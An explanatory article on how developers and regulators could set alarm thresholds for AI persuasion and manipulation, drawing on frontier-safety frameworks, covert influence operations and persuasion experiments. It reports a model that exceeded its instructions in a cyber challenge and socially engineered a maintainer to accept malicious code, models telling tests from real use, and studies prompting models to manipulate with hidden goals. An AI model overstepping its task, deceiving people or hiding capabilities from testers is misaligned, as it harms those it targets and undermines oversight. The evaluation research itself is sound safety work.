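# Early-warning thresholds for AI systems that influence people and information: building a capability index and choosing alarm levels

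## What an alarm level for AI influence is

An alarm level for AI influence is a test score, chosen in advance, at which a developer or public body starts to treat an AI system's ability to sway people as a problem that needs action. It is part of a wider AI safety practice in which companies test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and promise stronger safeguards once a model comes near a stated threshold. Influence became part of this practice because AI systems can persuade people, impersonate them and run large numbers of online accounts. The alarm should go off while the ability is still too weak to do severe harm, so that people have time to prepare for the stronger system that follows.

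OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced such a case in 2024. Its rulebook for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, graded models from low to critical in four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that works with text, sound and images, reports two persuasion studies. The text study compared how far articles and chatbots from GPT‑4o and articles by professional writers moved people's opinions on political topics. Overall the model did no better than the professionals, though it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. The voice study covered more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. A spoken conversation with the model shifted their party preference by 5.74 per cent, against 8.85 per cent for a conversation with a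 person, and a week later the model's effect had shrunk to less than 1 per cent.

OpenAI had registered its thresholds before it saw these numbers, which made them hard to change afterwards. Voice stayed at low risk, while text crossed marginally into medium. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion. A model's overall rating was the highest it received in any category, so this one marginal result made GPT‑4o a medium-risk model. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed a release, so the result did not block GPT‑4o's release.

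Eight months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. Google's AI laboratory, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September (Google DeepMind, 2025), and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still includes a separate assessment of it. Two of the largest developers therefore disagree about whether influence belongs in this kind of warning system.

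### What a test can measure

The information environment is the people, media, platforms and AI systems through which a society gets, shares and judges information. In a town election, it includes the candidates' posts, the local paper, the feed that ranks both, the chatbot a voter asks for a summary, and the neighbour who tells her the summary is wrong.

Capability means what an AI system can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to do this. For GPT‑4o, OpenAI tried a variety of methods, including custom training where that seemed relevant. Weak elicitation produces a score below what a determined user could reach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which could also cause testers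 to miss a dangerous capability before release. It is therefore safer to treat a capability score as a lower bound on what the system can do.

Propensity is how often an AI system does something, such as using manipulative tactics, under given instructions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) studied a propensity by testing how willing recent models were to persuade people on harmful topics. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were less willing than in an earlier round of tests, while Google's Gemini models were more willing.

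A system's capability and its propensity need not rise together. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when testers told it to persuade and when they only asked it to help someone decide. Yet an experiment with 610 people found no statistically significant difference between the two models in how far they changed beliefs and behaviour. Google gave the experiment more weight because its threshold concerns misuse. That seems right for misuse, since a hostile user will give the model whatever instructions are needed. Propensity matters more when someone asks an innocent question and the model responds with pressure.

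Persuasion is any influence meant to change beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation is the kind that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference with two models giving medical advice. One offers facts that help someone make a good decision about their health, and the other uses fear to press them into a bad one. King's definition of harmful manipulation requires a bad outcome, so it would exclude frightening a smoker into quitting, although the method is the same. A questionnaire can show that someone changed their mind, but it may not show whether a good argument or a scare changed it. In Google's experiment, the chatbot received a set of manipulative techniques that it could use or ignore, so some of the change it caused may have come from plain argument.

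### Digital and social abilities

Influence draws on two groups of abilities. One group, digital abilities, includes making images, audio and video, running accounts, and coordinating many invented personas so that they look like separate people. For example, GPT‑4o could produce a human-sounding voice from a short clip, and in rare cases during testing it imitated the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI listed impersonation fraud and the spread of false information among the possible harms.

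Social abilities are persuading people, gaining their trust and passing as human. The opinion studies of GPT‑4o measured persuasion. The evidence of trust was less formal and came from some early testers, who wrote to the model as if to a friend ("This is our last day together").

Either group can be harmless without the other. A system that argues brilliantly but talks only to people who open its app has limited reach, and a thousand accounts posting dull slogans may reach many people but convince hardly any. Telephone fraud needs both, because a copy of her grandson's voice keeps a grandmother on the line and the conversation that follows gets the money. An alarm that tracks only one group can fail to go off when the other group makes harm possible.

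The published tests focus more on the social side than the digital side, especially on conversation and written argument. King named subjects largely on the digital side for the next round of Google DeepMind's research: audio, video, images and agentic capabilities, which let a system carry out a series of actions by itself.

### Model, product and society

An alarm could track what a model can do, what a deployed product does, or what happens in society, and these measures may give very different results. For example, GPT‑4o could imitate voices, but the product allowed only a few preset ones. A separate program checked the audio as it was generated and blocked any voice that did not match. In OpenAI's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. Whether voice fraud rose or fell in a given country that year also depends on other companies' systems, on banks, and on whether families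 have learned to hang up and call back.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, also separates these. It lists evaluating systems and assessing their downstream impact as separate tasks, and covers monitoring the wider AI ecosystem in a different chapter, on the resilience of society.

Evidence about models is available first but is the most hypothetical. King warns that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Evidence about society is the most relevant, but it comes last, perhaps after the damage. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. An alarm meant to give advance notice has to rely mainly on evidence about the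 model, with product and social data used to check whether the model scores mean anything. Another reason to test the model without its product safeguards is that anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to remove those safeguards.

### The alarm level and the critical level

A capability index is one score that combines several capability measurements. Indices are already common in AI testing. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a safety index built from five evaluations, though it measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, rather than influence. An influence index might combine how much a system changes people's opinions in conversation, how well it passes as human, and how many accounts it can run before a platform detects them.

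The critical level is the capability at which severe harm becomes plausible without extra safeguards. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a similar threshold, called a gate, beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. For influence, one gate might be when a handful of people with little money could mount a deceptive election campaign that once required the resources of a state.

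The alarm level is a measured score, set below the critical level, at which a warning goes out so that there is time to act before the critical level is reached. The critical level is a judgement about actors, defences and consequences in the world, which no test measures directly. Setting an alarm level therefore requires an argument about how a score on a particular test relates to that judgement, and the argument can be wrong even if the test is flawless.

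Google's cybersecurity results illustrate the difference between the two levels. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it above the alarm level (Google calls this an "alert threshold"). It solved none of a newer set of 13 challenges from start to finish. Each of these simulated a complete attack, and Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. The company kept its safeguards as a precaution. In the same report, the manipulation scores did not come near even the alarm level.

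The safety buffer is the distance between the alarm level and the critical level. Lead time is the time from the alarm until a system reaches the critical level. The buffer is measured in points on a scale and lead time in weeks or months, and dividing the buffer by the rate of progress gives the lead time. If scores start to climb twice as fast, the same buffer gives half the lead time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for this with more frequent tests or adjusted alarm levels.

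A false alarm is a warning about a system below the critical level. A missed alarm is a failure to warn about a system at or above that level, which might happen if testers used weak prompts on a very persuasive model. By this definition, Gemini 3 Pro's cyber warning was a false alarm. That isn't embarrassing, because anyone who sets the alarm below the critical level to gain lead time accepts some false alarms. Deciding how many to accept is harder, because each one causes extra work and delay, and people learn to ignore warnings after a long run of false ones.

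### Users and tasks

Developers are the obvious users of an alarm level, since they can test a model before anyone else sees it and can hold it back. Regulators can use one too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to the European Union's AI Act and to California's law on frontier AI, so some testing that began as voluntary now also serves legal duties. An election authority cannot change a model, but it works to a fixed date, and a few months' notice would let it prepare voters and agree with platforms on how to report impersonation. Platforms can see the accounts themselves and how they act together, which developers often cannot. These users can set different alarm levels, because a warning that justifies a public information campaign may be far too weak to justify blocking a release.

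Whoever builds the system faces the same tasks, in roughly this order:

1. Choose what to measure. OpenAI chose changes in political opinion. A team worried about fraud would have chosen something else and might have reached another rating for the same model.
2. Run the tests, with serious elicitation and a fair comparison. GPT‑4o's scores mean something because there were human writers and human speakers to set beside them.
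3. Combine the results. Twelve comparisons in the text study fed into one rating, and the worst category then decided the rating of the whole model. Averaging the four categories could have hidden the persuasion result.
4. Set the level, before the results come in. This is partly a choice, and choices change: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google's alarm level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but after a revision of the framework the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not.
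5. Attach a response. At OpenAI a medium rating permitted release, while a high one would have meant no release until safeguards had brought the score down. Without some consequence of this sort, a crossed line is only an entry in a report.

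## How an AI ability leads to harm in the information environment

A team choosing what to measure does better to start with a harm, list what has to happen before it, and then ask which AI abilities would make each of those steps easier. If the team started with the things AI models do well and asked what might go wrong with each, the list would be long, and most of the abilities on it would never hurt anyone.

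Most harms from influence need five steps. Someone needs access to a channel that carries messages to people. Those people have to pay attention. Some of them have to change a belief or act differently. The change has to last for as long as it matters. Finally, it has to happen to enough people to cause harm on the scale the team worries about.

### Two scenarios

Suppose a foreign government wants to turn voters against a candidate without revealing that it is involved. It first has to reach them. New accounts have no followers, and platforms remove accounts that seem to act together, so the government needs personas that pass as real people, or a way into an outlet that already has readers. Its messages then compete for attention with everything else voters see. If they change a voter's mind, the change has to last until polling day. The spoken conversations that OpenAI tested with GPT‑4o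 had almost no effect left after a week, so they would be useless months before the vote but might help just before it. The number of votes the government needs to change depends on the margin, and a few hundred may decide a close local race.

The abilities worth measuring for this scenario are running personas that platforms fail to detect, writing text that local readers believe a local wrote, and changing people's minds in short, unsolicited exchanges.

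Suppose a person talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a year. The chatbot doesn't have to seek access or attention, because the user opens the app. It may change the user's behavior without ever making an argument. The user might start by asking it whether to trust a news story, then whether to see a friend, and after some months might rarely decide such things without it. Each conversation renews the effect of the last, so persistence is much less of an obstacle than in the campaign. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. If one in a thousand of them (an invented rate) developed an unhealthy reliance, that would be 700,000 people.

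This harm can happen without anyone intending it, so the model's propensity matters more here than in the campaign. A tester would want to measure how often the system flatters users or discourages them from asking anyone else, and how their reliance on it changes over months. A ten-minute test would miss nearly all of this. The same model could therefore be close to the critical level in one scenario and far from it in the other.

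Some harms require influencing only one person, so reach hardly matters. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an incident in summer 2026 in which a model went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering (deceiving people to get past security) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

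### A simple chain

For harms that do depend on numbers, a short formula links the steps:

lasting changes = people reached × share persuaded × share of changes that last

Here is an invented campaign. It reaches 1,000,000 people and persuades 5 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of those changes last until the vote:

1,000,000 × 5% × 40% = 20,000 lasting changes

The organisers then switch to a model that is twice as persuasive. In the meantime, platforms have found most of their accounts, so they reach only 100,000 people:

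100,000 × 10% × 40% = 4,000 lasting changes

The more persuasive model does a fifth as much harm because the three factors multiply, and a tenfold loss of reach outweighs a doubling of persuasiveness. The organisers would have to reach 500,000 people with the new model to get back to 20,000. An index that measured only persuasion would have risen even though this campaign had become less dangerous.

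The factors also differ in how far they can grow. A share persuaded of 5 per cent can grow at most twentyfold, and nobody expects it to get near that. Reach can grow 100,000-fold, from a thousand people to a hundred million. A sudden gain in distribution could therefore matter more than any plausible gain in persuasiveness.

The formula is crude. It has no term for people who pass a message on to others. It also treats the factors as independent, though a pushy system might persuade more people at first and keep fewer of them afterwards. Finally, it measures lasting change rather than harm, so it gives the same result whether a chatbot persuades 20,000 people to test their smoke alarms or to stay away from the polls.

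### Covert operations in 2026

The best field evidence on covert campaigns comes from AI developers that detect them on their own systems. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose operators had used ChatGPT, one run from Russia and the other from Iran.

The Russian operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, these employees seem to have researched much of what the center published themselves, without AI. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks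 and official denials.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes one episode that spread especially far. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

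The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and midsize publications. Roughly a dozen outlets published close to 100 articles between them, and one of these outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports a 5 for the Russian operation, a 4 for the Iranian articles and a 2 for the Iranian comments. The Russian operation was the first of those OpenAI has disrupted to reach a 5.

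Earlier cases had mostly done worse. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, its first report of this kind, found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences, and none of the five operations scored above 2. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a campaign from China against American data centres that showed no meaningful spread beyond its own activity. The campaign received the lowest grade, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published two months later, describes an elaborate fake think tank with its own "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. This campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

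The two Iranian grades are useful to compare because the operators and the AI tools were the same. Articles in existing outlets travelled much further than comments from unknown accounts, a pattern OpenAI sees across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians get into legitimate outlets by giving them language authentic enough to publish, which they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. A test of opinion change in conversation would not detect this ability, but a test in which editors judge submissions without knowing who wrote them might.

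None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. The Breakout Scale measures spread, and someone who read an Iranian article may not have been persuaded by it. The Russian operators took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, so their own account of their success is weak evidence. OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. AISI says more generally that examples like these illustrate a risk but don't show how effective the influence was.

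### AI in the US midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 tested AI persuasion on a much larger scale, and mostly in the open. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts spending on AI-generated ads at $187 million or more, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans. The campaigns conceded that the ads had not been very effective. A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

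Because of those reply rates, the formula counts someone among the "people reached" only after they pay attention. At 1.7 per cent, a campaign would have to text about 59 million people to have conversations with 1,000,000 of them. If the invented campaign above had merely sent a million texts, it would have had 17,000 conversations and could not have persuaded 50,000 people, however good its model was.

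Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. If AI messages had moved many voters late in the race, Republicans, who sent most of them, should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the ads. A shift of half a point could decide a close seat but would not show up in such data.

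The spending figure also needs careful interpretation, because it counts ads that campaigns made with AI, and many of those may have been ordinary ads produced more cheaply. It reflects how popular the tool was with campaigns, but gives very little evidence of how persuasive a model can be when it answers a voter's objections one by one.

### Simon's case: attention is the hard part

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that AI systems can persuade people, but argues that this is the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. In most experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, so they have access to the participants and their attention before the test begins.

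Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, each persuaded voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI, against $100 with traditional methods. At those prices, the 50,000 people whom the invented campaign persuades, before any of them change back, would cost between $2.4 million and $3.75 million instead of $5 million. The saving is modest, considering that AI makes writing the messages almost free. Most of the remaining cost is presumably delivery, which a better model does little to reduce.

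Other evidence supports this. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1 per cent) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. The AI in such studies also has two advantages that a doorstep canvasser lacks. Tadepalli says that people who volunteer probably don't hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default.

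Simon's argument is convincing for covert campaigns, which have to build an audience from nothing. It is much weaker for companion chatbots, whose users return every evening, and for assistants that people already consult about news or shopping. 虎嗅网 raises the possibility that if people came to go through one AI system for search, shopping and political information, even a small effect per conversation could give its owner great power. It also warns that people have feared every new medium in this way and have usually overestimated the effect. Still, the bottlenecks Simon describes mostly hold back outsiders, and do little to constrain a company with hundreds of millions of users or someone who gains control of its model.

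### Linch's tiers of persuasive ability

The research organisation Forethought has published an attempt to say how good AI persuasion is overall. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses a broad definition that includes building relationships, capturing attention and swaying whole populations, as well as arguing with one person. It sets out four rough tiers:

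1. The median human.
2. The median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating.
3. The best humans, for example Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion.
4. Superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects.

In October 2026 Linch placed AI systems between the first tier and the second. Linch accepts that AI models had by then beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments, but gives more weight to evidence from outside experiments, where the reach and effects of AI persuasion look much smaller than professional-level ability would suggest. The experiments were also narrow. For example, the canvassers were raising donations of less than a pound, and success at that may not carry over to larger gifts.

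*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), a follow-up from December, ranks AI systems from the middle of the year between professionals and the best humans at persuasion in the laboratory, but between the median human and professionals in the real world. Part of the evidence for the real-world ranking is that people in persuasion-heavy industries have adopted AI about as much as other office workers, and far less than software engineers. If AI were at professional level in sales or marketing, one would expect rapid adoption in those fields.

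For setting an alarm, it is more useful to rate an ability twice, once in the laboratory and once in the world, than to rate it once. The gap between the two ratings is roughly the effect lost in the world without the steps that the laboratory provides. That gap could close quickly if someone found a way to provide those steps in the world, and the laboratory score would not change when that happened.

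### Why weak effects may mislead

One reply to both Simon and Linch is that AI influence may have had weak effects so far because few people have used it seriously, or because those who did got poor performance from their models.

Evidence from 2026 gives the first half of the reply some support. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and only a minority of their requests were for fake material. Their high grade on the Breakout Scale is weak evidence about AI persuasion, and a low grade would be too. The midterm money went to ads, which can't respond to the viewer, and only a few campaigns tried conversation. Linch takes the slow uptake in sales and marketing as a sign that the tools are not good enough yet, but businesses also adopt useful tools late.

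Linch illustrates poor elicitation by comparing two studies of GPT‑4o. OpenAI had the model write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and paid contractors to rate them. The model scored at about the 78th percentile of the human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran accounts on the forum using the same model. Those accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed people's minds.

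Some of that gap comes from comparing different measures, since a contractor's rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Some of it probably comes from lying, because the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. No ethics board would allow this in an ordinary experiment, but hostile users face no such restriction, so a laboratory score obtained without such deception may understate what they could achieve.

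The Zurich result doesn't contradict Simon's point. People go to that forum to read arguments against their own views, so the accounts had access and attention from the start. Better elicitation persuades a larger share of the people reached, but doesn't by itself reach more people. The 2026 evidence fits both explanations for the weak effects, but they lead to different expectations. If the cause is that the ability is little used, effects should grow as campaigns move from ads to conversations, even with today's models. If the cause is attention, more spending on the same channels will change little, and monitoring should focus on distribution.

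Someone building an alarm cannot wait to find out which is right, because the alarm has to go off before heavy use begins. The field evidence suggests that severe harm from AI-run campaigns has not yet appeared, but it does not show that the ability is missing.

### Candidate components for an index

Both scenarios suggest measuring more than persuasion, and an index from another field offers some ideas. Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) revised the index that EU DisinfoLab, a European research group, uses to judge the likely impact of a single false or unverified claim. The revised version has eight indicators, including views, shares, the number of platforms carrying the claim and whether a mainstream outlet picked it up. More than a million views earn three points, for instance, and 10,000 or fewer earn none.

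The revision also adds a point when AI manages the accounts that spread the claim, and another for personas that hide that they are AI-generated. This mixes means with results, because a claim can receive both points even if no one reads it. Anyone designing an alarm would do better to separate the two, as the table's last column does.

| Candidate component | Step it serves | Scenario | Where the evidence comes from |
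|---|---|---|---|
| Running many personas without detection | Access | Campaign | Model test on a closed, simulated platform |
| Writing that editors accept as a person's work | Access | Campaign | Model test with editors who don't know the author |
| Starting and holding a conversation with people who did not ask for one | Attention | Campaign | Model test with consenting participants, checked against reply rates in the field |
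| Opinion change after a conversation | Change of belief | Both | Controlled experiment |
| Change in what people do, such as donating | Change of behaviour | Both | Controlled experiment |
| Share of the change that remains weeks later | Persistence | Both | Follow-up with the same participants |
| Trust and reliance over months | Change and persistence | Relationship | Long study with consenting users |
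| Cost per persuaded person, including delivery | Enough people | Campaign | Model test combined with market prices |
| Number of regular users and time spent | Access, attention and enough people | Relationship | Product data from the developer |
| Views, shares, platforms and media pickup, as in Miguel Serrano and colleagues | Access, attention and enough people | Campaign | Public data after the event |

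The last two rows describe a product and a society, so no one can fill them in for a model before its release. They should be reported alongside the index rather than included in it.

The table has no row for defences, such as how quickly platforms remove fake accounts or whether editors check who their contributors are, although these determine how much harm an ability causes. It also has no row for who is affected, so 20,000 changed votes across a country count the same as 20,000 in one close district, and the lone software maintainer does not appear at all. The opinion rows do not separate manipulation from honest argument, which would require a record of the methods the system used. Some damage also occurs without persuading people towards a particular view. If enough people have encountered convincing fakes, they may stop believing genuine recordings too, and a survey about candidates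 or policies would not detect this.

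## Measuring how well AI systems influence people

Opinion change after a conversation is by far the best studied of these components. AISI's Human Influence team alone has run dozens of studies in two years, with more than 80,000 participants. But very few people have published measurements of the cost of maintaining a convincing false persona. A team building an index will therefore have good data for some rows of the table and almost none for others.

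### The steps of a persuasion trial

The usual method is a randomised trial, the design that medical researchers use to test drugs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, used it to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Their first three experiments went like this:

1. Recruit. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and earned about £12 an hour.
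2. Record the starting belief. Each participant gave three ratings from 0 to 100 on one of ten British policy proposals, and the average was their starting attitude.
3. Randomise. Software assigned each participant by chance to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about something neutral and non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.
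4. Converse. The two exchanged text messages for between two and ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes.
5. Measure again, with the same three ratings.
6. Compare with the control group.
7. Follow up. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their ratings again, five to ten months after the conversation.

The control group is needed because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to change them. Suppose average support rises from 40 to 54 among people who talked to the AI, and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The AI's persuasive effect is then 13 points rather than 14. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and stubbornness, so a large difference between them at the end almost certainly comes from the conversation.

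The choice of control also changes what the result means. Google DeepMind's researchers gave their control group cards that argued for the same side as the chatbot, so they measured how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading one-sided information. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the whole effect of a persuasive conversation. The added effect will usually be smaller than the whole effect, even for the same model.

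### Effect size, confidence interval and human baseline

An effect size measures how large a change is, and researchers express it in several ways. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue with people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They report the effect of one conversation as 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and a 21-percentage-point shift in how people would vote on the proposal.

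These are three descriptions of the same conversation. A five-point scale spans four steps, so 0.49 points is about 12 per cent of its length. That is close to the 13 points out of 100 that AI systems achieved in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Comparing the 21 directly with the 13 would wrongly suggest that one chatbot was far more persuasive than the other. The 21 is larger because it counts people who crossed the line between supporting the proposal and not supporting it, and people already near that line need only a small change in opinion to cross it.

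A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval includes zero, the experiment has not ruled out the possibility of no effect.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for around 1,000 conversations with each kind of human persuader and got intervals of roughly 1.5 points either side of the estimate. An alarm often depends on whether a new model is two or three points more persuasive than the last one, which a small trial cannot determine. Google's comparison of two Gemini models, with 610 people, could easily have missed a difference that several thousand participants would reveal.

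A human baseline, the score that people get on the same task, helps someone who has never seen the test judge whether 13 points is a lot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) instead compared seven models with ordinary campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models did better than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Advertisements are a natural baseline for an election authority, but a company worried about fraud would learn more from a comparison with human swindlers, which is much harder to arrange.

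### AI against debaters and canvassers

Earlier studies had mostly compared AI with people recruited online, who have little reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the strongest human opponents and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points above control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
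| Best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, in which the AI did slightly better, so that row adds up to a different total from the others. The debaters had chosen the topics they thought they could argue best. Even so, the highest estimate for any individual human in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, about 4 below the AI average.

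During the coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

The coached debaters matched the AI in one condition, when the researchers made it write shorter messages and reply more slowly. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. In this condition it wrote about 55 words per message and took about 92 seconds to reply, much like a debater. The difference between the two sides was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

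The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The experiment cannot show that the number of claims caused the effect, because the restriction changed both length and speed. But it suggests that a test with a tight word limit would badly underestimate how persuasive a model is, and that a model could become more persuasive by saying more in the same time.

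In the fourth experiment, each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers or a control chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants who talked to Claude gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

As Linch objected, these are very small sums. The canvassers' firm had previously raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Participants could give at most £1, out of money they had only just received, and the canvassers had to work by text. The experiment does show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. Another AISI study found the same for signing a petition, which is also a small commitment. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that among 14,779 British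 adults, a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21 per cent to about 40 per cent.

Most of the attitude change did not last. Among people who answered the follow-up survey, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. An index that used only the immediate score would overstate the lasting change from one conversation almost sevenfold. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and this matters a great deal for assistants that people use every day.

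### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

None of these results separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure the two separately, using Gemini 3 Pro, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

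Participants believed the tasks had small but concrete consequences. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

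In each study, about a third of participants read the one-sided cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy, but was not told to manipulate them. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. The researchers looked for eight tactics in the model's replies to the policy questions, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and "othering", which means turning people against a group.

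In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. However, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In finance, the version instructed to manipulate did better on one outcome, strengthening a view that people already leaned towards. In health, it reversed more people's preferences. The researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health studies, so those results compare the two sets of instructions, but not how often the model used the tactics.

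The connection may be weak because the model with only a goal was already persuasive on policy, leaving little for the tactics to add. Another possible reason is that most replies from the manipulative version contained none of the eight tactics, so participants in both groups read a lot of ordinary argument.

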